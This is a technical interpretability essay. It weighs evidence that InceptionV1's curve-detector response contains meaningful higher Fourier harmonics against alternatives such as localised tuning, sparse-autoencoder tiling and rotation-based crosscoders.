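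The researchers emphasise the first three harmonics and do not describe any later one as comparable, but the cutoff is less definite in the data. Harmonic 4 has 60% of the share of harmonic 3, and harmonic 3 has 66% of the share of harmonic 2, so the shares fall at a fairly steady rate after the first harmonic. In the raw response, the drop from harmonic 3 to harmonic 4 is steeper, to 44%, but there is still no obvious cutoff.

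The block could not have created the higher harmonics itself. Because it is active at every orientation, its contribution is

$$m(\theta)=\gamma\,x(\theta)\,D^\top D,$$

which is the projection of the activations onto the block's subspace, multiplied by a constant. Like any weighted sum, a projection can shrink or remove harmonics but can't add new ones. Fel and colleagues also ran a test in which they replaced everything beyond the first harmonic with random noise, and the higher harmonics almost disappeared.

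One can find higher harmonics without a BSF. They are more prominent in the raw response than after the block, and anyone with the network and a set of drawn curves could measure them. The BSF adds evidence that a large part of the curve response belongs to a single group of directions that a featurizer can find without any information about orientation.

### What the block leaves out

The block gives more weight to the first harmonic because it keeps a larger share of that harmonic's variance. In the table, the ratio of the second harmonic's variance to the first's falls from 25.9/43.6 = 0.59 in the raw response to 18.3/58.9 = 0.31 in the block. The block therefore keeps the second harmonic's variance at about 52% of the rate at which it keeps the first's. The figure is 53% for the third harmonic and 72% for the fourth.

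The same numbers limit how much of the response's variance the block can capture. The first harmonic accounts for 43.6% of the raw response's variance, and projecting onto the block's subspace can't increase the first harmonic's variance. Since the first harmonic makes up 58.9% of the variance the block keeps, the block keeps at most 43.6/0.589 = 74% of the raw variance. At least 26% must lie outside its subspace.

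This calculation assumes that the raw response is the whole activation vector entering the featurizer. Fel and colleagues report that 56% of the variance of the block's input lies outside the first harmonic, which agrees with the raw row of the table. If the row described only the part of the input inside the block's subspace, the two spectra would be identical, because the projection could change only the scale of that part.

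The single block that Fel and colleagues describe as reconstructing the whole curve manifold covers all orientations, but by this calculation it misses at least a quarter of the response's variation with orientation. The missing part contains more of the higher harmonics. Some of it may be in other blocks, as in the splits that Jerpelea and Ananthram found, and some may not be in any block. Measuring the spectrum of every block that fires during the rotation, and of the remaining reconstruction error, would show where the missing part is.

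It is harder to explain why the block favours the first harmonic. Its 16 dimensions have room for eight separate planes, which is enough for the curve response alone. But the featurizer learns its directions from training activations, where orientation varies along with everything else about an image, so the block may use some of its dimensions for other kinds of variation, such as the radius of a curve, or for unrelated features.

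Part of the block's second harmonic could come from other features that share the block, such as line detectors, which also respond to curves. Rotating a straight line and measuring how strongly it activates the block would help check this.

### How many dimensions the response uses

Fel and colleagues found that blocks in DINOv3 use two to four dimensions on average, even when they have 16. They measured this with the *stable rank*, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. A block that uses three directions equally has a stable rank of 3.

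The curve manifold has a similar stable rank. If the first harmonic spreads its 58.9% equally over two directions, each has about 29.5%, and the stable rank is 1/0.295, or about 3.4. It is this low because the first harmonic dominates, and three or four directions may not be enough to describe the manifold. If each harmonic has its own plane, the first three take up six dimensions and the first four take up eight.

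Most of the group's experiments on DINOv3 used three-dimensional blocks. A block of that size could hold the first harmonic and only one direction of the second, so it would have missed most of the structure that appeared in InceptionV1. Other networks could have similar harmonics, and small blocks would tend to miss them or split them across several blocks.

Fel and colleagues also plotted the block's contribution in the plane of each harmonic. It traces a loop that winds once, twice or three times per turn of the curve, depending on the harmonic. Harmonics wind this way by definition, so the winding is not separate evidence. But clean loops suggest that the planes are close to perpendicular, because otherwise the other harmonics would distort the loops.

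### How far the measurement can be checked

Fel and colleagues have released code for training BSFs, so others can fit new ones to InceptionV1. But to reproduce the spectrum exactly, others would also need details missing from the account of the curve experiment, including which early layer was used, how many blocks there were, how many could be active at once, the radius of the curves and how the curve block was picked.

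The tuning width of curve neurons depends on the curve's radius, so the spectrum in the table may apply only to the curves the researchers drew. Repeating the measurement at several radii would show whether the second and third harmonics stay large or vary with the radius.

The featurizer's random seed may also matter. The researchers repeated the noise test 200 times, but this measures variability in the noise, not in the featurizer. Features often split in one training run and not in another, so a second BSF could divide the curve response differently. The raw spectrum doesn't depend on the seed because it comes directly from the network.

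Apparently no one has replicated the curve experiment. The closest work is a brief report by Jerpelea and Ananthram that BSFs trained on DINOv3 and CLIP contain separate blocks for orientation, colour, position, spatial frequency and shape. They found the blocks using rendered images but did not publish a harmonic spectrum.

### Learned symmetries and the energy model

Fel and colleagues interpret the harmonics as symmetries the network has learned. In their account, the first harmonic encodes the direction of a curve over the full 360°, the second encodes orientation without direction, and the third repeats every 120°.

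This is most convincing for the second harmonic, since it is often useful to know that a contour runs vertically, whichever way it bends. Turning a curve by 120° has no comparable meaning, and the researchers don't suggest one. A third harmonic could also come from localised tuning or the square pixel grid, without any learned symmetry.

Fel and colleagues conclude that InceptionV1's families with a period of 180° read the second harmonic from the curve manifold. They describe these neurons as curve detectors, but the families that Olah and colleagues listed detect lines, edges and similar patterns. Fel and colleagues did not trace any weights between the curve block and these neurons. The shared period is compatible with their explanation, but line detectors would have a period of 180° even if the curve manifold had no second harmonic.

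Fel and colleagues also compare the curve block with the *energy model* of the visual cortex, which Adelson and Bergen proposed in 1985. The model accounts for neurons that respond to a striped pattern at one orientation wherever its stripes fall. It uses two filters with the same orientation, whose own stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart. If the pattern has strength $A$ and its stripes are at phase $\phi$, the filters produce $A\cos\phi$ and $A\sin\phi$. Squaring and adding them gives

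$$(A\cos\phi)^2+(A\sin\phi)^2=A^2,$$

which measures the strength of the pattern and doesn't depend on the position of its stripes.

The same calculation gives the length of a block, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For a response that follows a perfect circle, this length depends on how strongly the curve is present, not on its orientation. The energy model discards the phase at this stage, but a BSF keeps the coordinates, so a researcher can still recover the orientation. According to Fel and colleagues, the curve block applies the same principle one level up, using a few Fourier components to represent the orientation of a curve instead of the phase of an edge.

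The comparison explains well why a network might represent an angle with a pair of numbers. It explains less about higher harmonics, because the two filters correspond to a sine and a cosine of the phase, which make up only the first harmonic. The model has no counterpart to the curve block's second and third harmonics, so it can't predict that they would carry 18% and 12% of the variance.

In V4, a later area of the visual cortex, neurons respond to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on an object. By analogy, Fel and colleagues expect that in deeper layers of the network, BSFs will find blocks that combine these two properties, but they have not yet tested this.

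## What the higher harmonics show and what they do not

A Fourier series can reproduce any periodic response, so Fel and colleagues tested whether the higher harmonics in the curve response could be an artefact. Noise, the choice of subspace or the featurizer could each add variance to harmonics 2 and 3. The researchers argue that a harmonic matters only if it explains a large share of the variance, so they compared the measured shares with those that noise would produce.

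### The comparison with noise

The researchers split the response entering the curve block into its first harmonic and everything else, which made up 56% of the variance. They kept the first harmonic and replaced the rest with Gaussian noise of the same total variance, drawn independently for each of the 1,800 orientations. They passed the result through the same trained block, calculated the spectrum, and repeated this for 200 noise draws. In a second version, they passed only the first harmonic through the block.

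| Input to the block | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real curve response | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The second row confirms that the block doesn't create harmonics. The real second harmonic is 470 times as large as in the third row, and the real third harmonic is 314 times as large. These gaps are about 1,500 and 900 standard deviations of the random draws.

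The appendix gives the noise level per harmonic as 0.06% in its text but 0.04% in its table. Noise that is independent between orientations spreads evenly over the roughly 900 harmonics that 1,800 samples can separate. If the input were all noise, each harmonic would get 1/900 of the variance, or 0.11%. The appendix's formula also gives 0.11%, although the text next to it gives 0.06%. That figure probably comes from the fact that noise makes up only 56% of the input, since 56% of 0.11% is 0.06% (1/1,800 would also round to it). The block passes on a smaller share of the noise than of the first harmonic, so noise makes up only 34.4% of the output, and 34.4% of 0.11% is 0.04%. The ratios of 470 and 314 match this lower figure. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

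The shares of 18% and 12% are more useful than the ratios, which depend on how finely the researchers sampled θ. With 3,600 orientations, the same noise would spread over twice as many harmonics, and both ratios would double. With 36 orientations, the ratios would be only about 10 and 6.

A more serious problem is that nobody expects a network's response to look like this noise. Turning a curve by 0.2° barely changes the picture, so most of the response should change gradually, which puts most of its variance in low harmonics. Almost any smooth response with a sizeable departure from a pure first harmonic would exceed this kind of noise by a factor of hundreds. The test rules out noise and the featurizer as the source of the higher harmonics but can't distinguish one smooth response from another.

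### The spectrum of localised tuning

The obvious smooth alternative is the one that researchers had already seen in individual neurons, which is a single bump around a preferred orientation. To work out its spectrum, suppose that $N$ neurons share a symmetric tuning curve $f$, each shifted to its own preferred orientation $\varphi_k$. If harmonic $n$ of $f$ has amplitude $A_n$, then harmonic $n$ of neuron $k$ is

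$$A_n\cos\big(n(\theta-\varphi_k)\big),$$

which has a variance of $A_n^2/2$ whatever the value of $\varphi_k$. Adding up the neurons gives a total of $NA_n^2/2$ for harmonic $n$, so its share is

$$s_n=\frac{NA_n^2/2}{\sum_m NA_m^2/2}=\frac{A_n^2}{\sum_m A_m^2}.$$

The whole population therefore has the same spectrum as any one of its neurons, even if the preferred orientations are unevenly spaced. If they are evenly spaced and the number of neurons is more than twice the highest harmonic considered, each harmonic also traces a circle in its own plane, at right angles to the others. The clean loops in the curve block would therefore also appear in a population of neurons with bump-shaped tuning curves.

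The first example is a rectified cosine, $f(\theta)=\max(0,\cos\theta)$. Its first harmonic has an amplitude of 1/2, its even harmonics have amplitudes of $2/(\pi(n^2-1))$, and its other odd harmonics are zero. The squared amplitudes of the first four harmonics are 0.25, 0.045, 0 and 0.0018, which are 84%, 15%, 0% and 0.6% of the total of 0.297. A population with this tuning has no third harmonic, so it can't explain the curve data. The rectified cosine is also 180° wide, about twice as wide as a curve neuron's bump.

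A Gaussian bump with standard deviation $\sigma$ does much better. Its harmonics have amplitudes proportional to $e^{-n^2\sigma^2/2}$, with $\sigma$ in radians, so their variances are proportional to $e^{-n^2\sigma^2}$. For $\sigma=20°$, or 0.349 radians, this variance factor is 0.885, 0.614, 0.334 and 0.142 for the first four harmonics, and its sum over all harmonics is 2.04.

| Share of variance over θ | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 | Harmonic 4 | All others |
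|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified cosine | 84.1% | 15.1% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gaussian bump, σ = 15° | 32.4% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
| Gaussian bump, σ = 20° | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Gaussian bump, σ = 25° | 54.0% | 30.5% | 11.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Top of a cosine, 90° wide | 46.2% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| InceptionV1, raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% | 6.3% |
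| InceptionV1, curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The 20° bump, whose only free parameter is σ, matches the raw response to within half a percentage point for harmonics 1, 3 and 4. It overestimates harmonic 2 by about four points and underestimates the total for the harmonics beyond the fourth by about three.

### Is 20° a realistic width?

The best available figure for the width of a real tuning curve comes from neuron 3b:379, whose input falls to zero about 45° from its preferred orientation. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20° falls to 8% of its peak at that distance, so the two widths are compatible.

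The tiling theory of Sengupta and colleagues also predicts the raw spectrum fairly well without any fitting. It predicts bumps shaped like the top of a cosine, $\max(0,\cos\theta-\cos\psi)$. We can set $\psi$ to 45° using only the rough width of one neuron, known in 2020, and nothing from the 2026 harmonic measurement. This gives the fifth row of the table, which is within six percentage points of the raw response in every column.

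The agreement is only a rough check, because the 45° figure comes from photographs, the spectrum comes from drawn curves, and tuning is wider for tighter curves. The real tuning curves are also jagged, which adds to the high harmonics and may explain part of the shortfall there.

The assumption that every neuron has the same tuning curve is easy to relax, because the population's spectrum is the average of the neurons' spectra, weighted by how much each neuron varies with θ. If half the variance comes from neurons with 15° bumps and half from neurons with 25° bumps, the shares are 43.2%, 28.4%, 15.2%, 7.3% and 5.8%. This removes most of the shortfall in the high harmonics, but a model with several widths can fit many spectra, so the better fit is only weak evidence for the model.

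The biggest idealisation is that only curve neurons respond. A drawn curve also excites line detectors, texture detectors and neurons with several unrelated functions, and the raw spectrum includes all their responses. Only ten of the 480 channels in 3b are curve detectors. A population of bumps is enough to produce roughly the observed spectrum, but so could other combinations of neurons.

Even so, the comparison changes how one should read the second harmonic. If the network had a special code for orientation without direction, as Fel and colleagues suggest, the second harmonic should be larger than localised tuning alone would make it. It is slightly smaller. For a Gaussian bump, the ratio of each harmonic's share to the next is

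$$\frac{s_n}{s_{n+1}}=e^{(2n+1)\sigma^2},$$

so each pair of neighbouring harmonics in the raw response gives its own estimate of σ. The three estimates are 24°, 17° and 20°. The second harmonic is a little weak compared with both its neighbours, and the third does not stand out either.

No Gaussian bump fits the block's spectrum. To put 59% in the first harmonic, a Gaussian needs a width of about 27.5°, which also puts 30% in the second, 9% in the third and 2% in the fourth. But the block keeps some harmonics more than others, so its spectrum reflects the featurizer as well as the network. The raw response is therefore the better guide to how InceptionV1 is tuned.

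### The same curve in different axes

All this might suggest that localised tuning is the real explanation and the harmonics are only a by-product. But as descriptions of the curve manifold, the two don't compete. If each harmonic traces a circle in its own perpendicular plane, the similarity between the responses to two orientations, with the average response removed, is

$$\tilde m(\theta)\cdot \tilde m(\theta')=\sum_n V_n\cos\big(n(\theta-\theta')\big),$$

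where $V_n$ is the variance of harmonic $n$. The spectrum and the total variance therefore fix every distance and angle on the manifold. A population of bumps could have exactly the same spectrum as a population in which pairs of neurons each carry one pure harmonic. One could then turn the first manifold into the second just by rotating activation space. The two populations would differ only in which directions happen to be individual neurons.

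That difference still matters for the network, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The published tuning curves for the ten curve detectors favour bumps, which measuring the manifold's shape alone could not have shown.

A later layer could also easily read the harmonics from bumps. Suppose ten neurons have evenly spaced 20° bumps, and a later neuron gives neuron $k$ a weight of $\cos2\varphi_k$. Its total input is then $5A_2\cos2\theta$ plus an eighth harmonic only 2.6% as large. This is an almost pure second harmonic, even though each neuron it reads responds with a bump. Fel and colleagues similarly say that the harmonics are real in the sense that a downstream layer or task could read them off, but that this alone doesn't make a harmonic important. The criterion is fairly weak, since a later layer could read any other weighted sum just as easily. Showing that a later layer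 actually reads the harmonics requires a separate test.

The harmonic description does reveal something that a list of ten bumps hides, which is how much each part of the response helps to separate similar orientations. If the curve turns by a small angle $\delta$, the average squared change in the response is approximately

$$\delta^2\sum_n n^2V_n,$$

because harmonic $n$ goes round its loop $n$ times as fast as the first. Using the raw shares, and counting only the first four harmonics, the first accounts for 10% of this change, the second for 25%, the third for 36% and the fourth for 28%. The third harmonic therefore does more than the first to distinguish a curve at 10° from one at 15°, although it has well under half the variance. This gives it a possible use that has nothing to do with a symmetry under turns of 120°.

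### Harmonics from the ReLU, the drawing and the pixels

The higher harmonics of the top of a cosine carry 54% of its variance, and in the tiling theory the ReLU creates all of them. A single ReLU could thus turn an input with no higher harmonics into a response close to the measured one. Fel and colleagues say that the network supplies the second and third harmonics, and they are right that the featurizer doesn't. The localised early curve detectors in 3a probably supply some of these harmonics through the weights that feed the layer, but the rest could come from the ReLU.

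The curvature of the drawn line also affects the spectrum. A very gentle curve looks almost straight within a neuron's window, and a straight line looks the same after half a turn. A neuron that responds partly to straight lines will therefore also respond a little to a gentle curve facing the wrong way. This adds a second, smaller bump half a turn from the main one, which raises the even harmonics and lowers the odd ones. Even a small second bump can make the second harmonic the largest. With 20° bumps, a second bump a tenth as high as the main one gives the first two harmonics about 37% and 38% of the variance. At a fifth of the height, they get 30% and 46%.

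The second harmonic of the raw response is much smaller than that, which suggests that the curves were bent enough and the layer was mostly free of echoes. The early curve detectors in 3a have echoes, so a larger second harmonic there would not be surprising.

Tighter drawn curves instead widen the tuning. A change in width from 20° to 25° raises the first harmonic from 43% to 54% and lowers the third from 16% to 12%. If localised tuning explains the spectrum, the higher harmonics should shrink as the drawn curves get tighter, by an amount predictable from the widths of the neurons' tuning curves. Features dedicated to particular harmonics would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

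The square pixel grid could contribute to the fourth harmonic because it looks the same after every quarter turn. A curve at 45° falls on the pixels differently from one at 0°. If this made every neuron's response up to 10% stronger or weaker, following $1+0.1\cos4\theta$, it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the fourth harmonic for evenly spaced 20° bumps, and about as much to the third. That is far too little to explain a fourth harmonic of 7.4%. The grid matters more for neurons that respond to curves at every orientation. Without it, their response would be constant, so it could be the source of all their variance over θ. Drawing the curves with smooth edges would reduce the effect, and comparing two ways of drawing them would show whether it is large enough to matter.

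### Phantom oscillations

Fel and colleagues describe the leading components of the block's response as Fourier modes. Localised neurons would also produce sinusoidal principal components, and such components can appear even when the data have no circular structure.

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss M. Shinn's demonstration of this under the name "phantom oscillations". When smooth signals of limited duration are shifted in time relative to one another, as is common in recordings of brain activity, their principal components oscillate even if none of the signals does. Smoothness in space has the same effect, and Dyer and Kording mention an old finding that the principal components of natural images resemble Fourier components.

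This happens because principal component analysis uses only the covariances in the data. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several Gaussian clouds together, and the outline of a dinosaur. They warn that plotting the strongest components against each other often produces shapes that appear meaningful. They also cite work in which jPCA, a more specialised method for finding rotations in neural activity, found rotations that weren't there.

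Ecologists call a related problem the horseshoe effect. When species replace one another along a single gradient, such as altitude, a plot of the sites by their first two components often forms an arch. The second component is then roughly a quadratic function of the first and doesn't represent a second environmental factor. Similarly, the first four harmonics of the curve response can take up eight dimensions, but all eight can be functions of one angle, the orientation.

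The researchers knew the orientation of every drawn curve and calculated the Fourier series directly from it, without using principal components, so the harmonic spectrum is not a phantom oscillation. The warning does apply to conclusions drawn from the spectrum. Dyer and Kording point out that many different signals have similar low-frequency profiles. In the table above, for example, two differently shaped bumps and a trained network give nearly the same numbers.

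The block is related to principal component analysis, in that a Grassmannian BSF with only one block, trained to minimise squared error, would learn the strongest principal components of its training data. However, the block does not simply keep the strongest harmonics of the curve response and drop the weak ones. Relative to the first harmonic, it keeps 72% of the fourth and only 52% of the second, although the second is more than three times as strong as the fourth in the raw response.

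### Rippled manifolds

Higher harmonics can be useful for a reason unrelated to noise or learned symmetries. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, breaks this curve into ten features that each respond to a limited range of counts, with about two active at a time. The researchers compare these features to curve detectors.

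They also trained 150 linear probes, one for each count. A probe's response peaks at its own count, falls off on both sides, then rises slightly again further away. They call this *ringing*, and the matching bends in the curve *ripples*.

Their explanation starts with points on a circle, each similar to its close neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. Representing this pattern exactly takes about as many dimensions as there are points. The best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the largest eigenvalues. That matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are harmonics, and dropping the rest of them causes the ringing.

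In a population of 20° bumps, for example, two bumps 111° apart hardly overlap, so their similarity is close to zero. Keeping only the constant part and the first two harmonics leaves five dimensions, the same number as in the researchers' example. The similarity between two orientations then falls from 1 at 0° to −0.14 at 111° and rises to 0.11 at 180°. This curve has ripples, even though the original similarity curve was a single bump.

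On this account, a network uses higher harmonics because it must distinguish nearby values using few dimensions. This agrees with the calculation that the third harmonic contributes more than the first to telling close orientations apart.

However, ripples don't require harmonics. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours and repelled by the rest. The points formed a rippled curve, although the simulation didn't use a Fourier series. A linear map can slide the Fourier version of the curve along itself by an angle $\delta$, by rotating the plane of each harmonic $n$ by $n\delta$. Generally, no linear map can do this for a curve like the simulated one.

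Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use this property. Some of its attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, shift the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full. This is evidence about weights, and nobody has reported anything comparable for InceptionV1's curve manifold. The fit to harmonics is good but not exact. Fourier components explain up to 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which the researchers attribute to the features covering wider ranges at higher counts.

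They add that Olah had predicted similar ripples for curve detectors and that later work observed them in InceptionV1's curve features. So the idea that these features lie on a curve with more than one harmonic predates the curve block.

It is less clear whether InceptionV1 is also short of dimensions. Negative similarities, the most obvious sign of ringing, can't occur between whole activation vectors after a ReLU, because none of their entries is negative. A shortage should still cut the spectrum off early, but 6.3% of the raw response's variance lies beyond the fourth harmonic, about twice as much as in a population of 20° bumps. The network seems to keep the full range of harmonics that its localised tuning produces, with no sign that they have been compressed into fewer dimensions.

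## Neurons, sparse features or one continuous subspace

Researchers have described InceptionV1's response to curves using three kinds of unit. Cammarata and colleagues used single neurons, later work used the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Fel and colleagues used one block of 16 directions. The choice matters because describing a circuit means saying which units the weights connect.

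### Curve features between the neurons

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on each of the network's first five layers. For 3b, the SAE covered only the 96 channels of the 5 × 5 branch, where the known curve neurons are concentrated. Its dictionary had 768 directions, eight times the number of channels. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. Gorton trained on 5 billion activations in total, sampling ten positions from each ImageNet image. Most positions produce only small activations, so those with large activations were sampled more often.

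Gorton then showed the network drawings of curves with many orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. Some SAE features had almost the same tuning as a known curve neuron. Others responded to orientations where the ten neurons leave a gap.

An SAE can't add information that the layer lacks, so some neurons must already have been responding to curves at those orientations. The ten curve neurons probably can't account for this by themselves. Suppose two of them have Gaussian responses with a standard deviation of 20° and prefer orientations 72° apart, as if the neuron between them were missing. Halfway between them, their summed response is only 40% of its value at either peak, and no choice of weights moves the peak to the middle. (At a spacing of 36°, the sum does peak in the middle.) A feature centred in a wide gap therefore has to draw on other neurons, including some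 that nobody had identified as curve detectors.

One of these is probably the double curve detector 3b:359. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. The double feature's maximum activation fell each time, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate features, but it also shows that the features an SAE finds depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

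Gorton presents these results as examples and does not try to show systematically how common they are. The original SAE was also trained only on the 5 × 5 branch of 3b, so it missed part of each curve feature. When Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole of 3b, curve features were among the most concentrated in that branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

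### Why a sparse code cuts a circle into pieces

An SAE's training objective can favor using many directions even for a perfect circle, $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, so finding more curve features doesn't mean that the network has more separate curve detectors.

Suppose that $N$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle, $\Delta=360°/N$ apart, and that the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest directions. If the point lies at an angle $t$ from the midpoint between them, their activations add up to $\cos t/\cos(\Delta/2)$. With $\Delta$ in radians, the average over the circle is

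$$\frac{\tan(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}.$$

This sum determines the L1 penalty. Other SAEs instead limit how many directions can be active at once. If the limit is one, the average squared error is $\tfrac12-\sin\Delta/(2\Delta)$.

| Directions | Average sum of activations, exact reconstruction | Squared error with one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5.0% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.6% |

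Cutting the circle into more pieces improves both scores, although most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. These SAEs also tiled the circle with ever shorter arcs, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of directions. They worry that a large SAE could use up its directions this way and never learn rarer features. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold took most of an SAE's 100 million directions, and the SAE learned only 3 million features. Whether this happens depends on how slowly the loss on the manifold keeps falling as it gets more directions, and they don't know whether it happens in real SAEs.

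However, when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and settled on about two directions per dimension. For a circle, this means four directions, one for each end of two axes.

The exception makes sense because a feature needs a threshold to cover only a short arc of a plain circle, and a given threshold produces the intended arc width at only one distance $r$. For example, a feature that fires when $r\cos(\theta-\varphi)$ exceeds 0.71 covers 90° of the circle at $r=1$, but it never fires at $r=0.5$ and covers about 139° at $r=2$.

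Gorton found many curve features in InceptionV1, whereas the result above might lead one to expect only a few, because the strength of a curve varies a great deal across photographs. The higher harmonics may explain the difference. On a plain circle, the projection onto any direction is a cosine, which falls to half its peak 60° away. In a population of neurons with 20° bumps, the projection onto the response to one orientation falls to half its peak 33° away and is close to zero beyond 85°. The feature is narrow even without a threshold, so a stronger curve makes the bump taller but no wider. An SAE can therefore tile a manifold that has higher harmonics even when the strength varies. Michaud and colleagues are unsure how ripples in a manifold would affect SAEs, and nobody seems to have tested this.

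Tiling is one of several possible outcomes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues say that an SAE *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on it. They call the result *shattering* if different parts of the manifold use almost entirely different directions, and *dilution* if the directions overlap but no small group covers the whole. On synthetic data, they moved an SAE between these outcomes by changing how many directions it could use at once.

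SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B showed dilution, meaning that adding directions kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it occupied. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives the example of temperature, with one feature for cold weather at one end of the manifold and another for extreme heat at the other. Features for calendar years were less tidy, as some fired on every tenth year and encoded the last digit.

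A comparable feature in InceptionV1 would have two or three peaks around the circle. Each curve feature that Gorton plotted responds to one narrow range of orientations, but Gorton plotted only a selection. An SAE could have learned features with several peaks that nobody recognised as curve features.

The only direct check on tiling in InceptionV1 is inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues trained an SAE with 7,680 directions on 3b and found that a meaningful fraction of the directions had a nearly identical neighbour. Fine tiling would produce this, but so would duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent. Similarity between directions may also be the wrong test, since in Llama it was a poor guide to which features shared a manifold. For curve features, rotating a curve would distinguish tiles from duplicates, because duplicates would have the same tuning curve and tiles would have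 shifted copies of it.

### Recognising symmetry from rotated images

An ordinary SAE treats the features for a curve at 0° and at 22.5° as unrelated. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built this relation into training. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations at once from one set of features.

The group crosscoder uses the activations of 3b at one position in a photograph to predict the activations at the matching position in 32 versions of the photograph. These versions are 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images. Each feature therefore has 32 segments, one per version. (Gorton calls them blocks, but they are unrelated to the blocks of a BSF.) For example, the segment for 90° describes how the layer responds when whatever activates the feature is rotated by 90°.

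Rotating a feature moves its segments around the list. To compare two features, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements and takes the highest cosine similarity, so rotated copies of the same feature score close to 1. In a two-dimensional map based on this score, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had found by hand. The features of an ordinary SAE formed much less distinct clusters.

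Comparing the segments within one feature shows its symmetry without a Fourier decomposition. For the curve features, the segments match again only after a full turn, so the period is 360°. For feature 295, which responds to lines, segments half a turn apart also match, so the period is 180°.

The segments contain more information than this yes-or-no test uses. Subtract the average over all rotations, and let $c$ be the average dot product between segments half a turn apart, divided by their average squared length. Since a half turn reverses only the odd harmonics, $c$ is the even share of the variance minus the odd share, and

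$$\text{even share}=\frac{1+c}{2}.$$

For a straight line, $c=1$. For the raw curve response that Fel and colleagues measured, $c$ would be between −0.33 and −0.21, depending on how the variance beyond the fourth harmonic divides between even and odd harmonics. The response therefore clearly doesn't repeat after 180°, even though at least a third of its variance is in even harmonics. Checking only whether a feature repeats after 180° would miss the second harmonic. With 16 rotations, a Fourier transform of the segments would separate harmonics up to the eighth, but Gorton's paper doesn't include one.

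The match for feature 295 may also reveal little about the network, since any neuron's response to a straight line repeats after 180°. The method correctly identified a line feature, but it didn't show that the network discarded information about direction.

### Curve features in a vision transformer

Curve features also appear in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them by attention, with no convolutions between layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of three such models and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of a model trained to classify images, it found curve features that each respond to a particular angle and together cover the full circle.

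They also traced the inputs of a feature for the upper half of a curve, using gradients to estimate how strongly each earlier feature affected it. Colour-contrast features fed a line feature, line features fed a simple curve feature, and both curve and line features fed the more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order. This similarity is good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one network or to convolution.

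The separate curve features found in the transformer are weaker evidence about the right unit of analysis. An SAE tends to split a continuous manifold into pieces, so it would probably have produced separate curve features even if the transformer kept orientation in one subspace. The researchers didn't calculate a harmonic spectrum, so it is unknown whether the transformer's curve response has strong higher harmonics.

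The same work compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features. The score is the share of the model's output for the target class that remains when everything outside the circuit is fixed at a typical value, averaged over circuits of different sizes. In the classifier, feature circuits scored 94% and neuron circuits 61%. The scores were 85% and 43% in DINOv2, and 82% and 32% in CLIP.

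This advantage may not carry over to InceptionV1, where every neuron has its own ReLU. The neurons in the comparison are apparently coordinates of the transformer's *residual stream*, a running total to which every layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on those coordinates individually, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

### Do neurons that repeat after 180° read the second harmonic?

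Fel and colleagues claim that curve-detecting neurons with a period of 180° read the second harmonic. If they are right, this would connect the harmonics to the weights and to later computation, so it matters which neurons they mean.

The paper by Fel and colleagues credits the observation to Olah et al. (2020), which could refer to several articles from that year. Their blog post cites *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. But the statement about families wrapping around at 180° appears in Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance, where the examples with this period detect lines and edges, not curves. The claim therefore seems to describe the wrong neurons.

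One could restate it as a claim about line neurons, which also respond to curves. If such a neuron's response to a rotating curve repeats after 180°, the odd harmonics in its input from the curve manifold must add up to zero at every orientation where it fires. A finite sum of harmonics can't be zero over a range of angles unless each harmonic is zero. The weights must therefore cancel every odd harmonic, including the first, which is the largest part of the response. Real neurons would do this only approximately.

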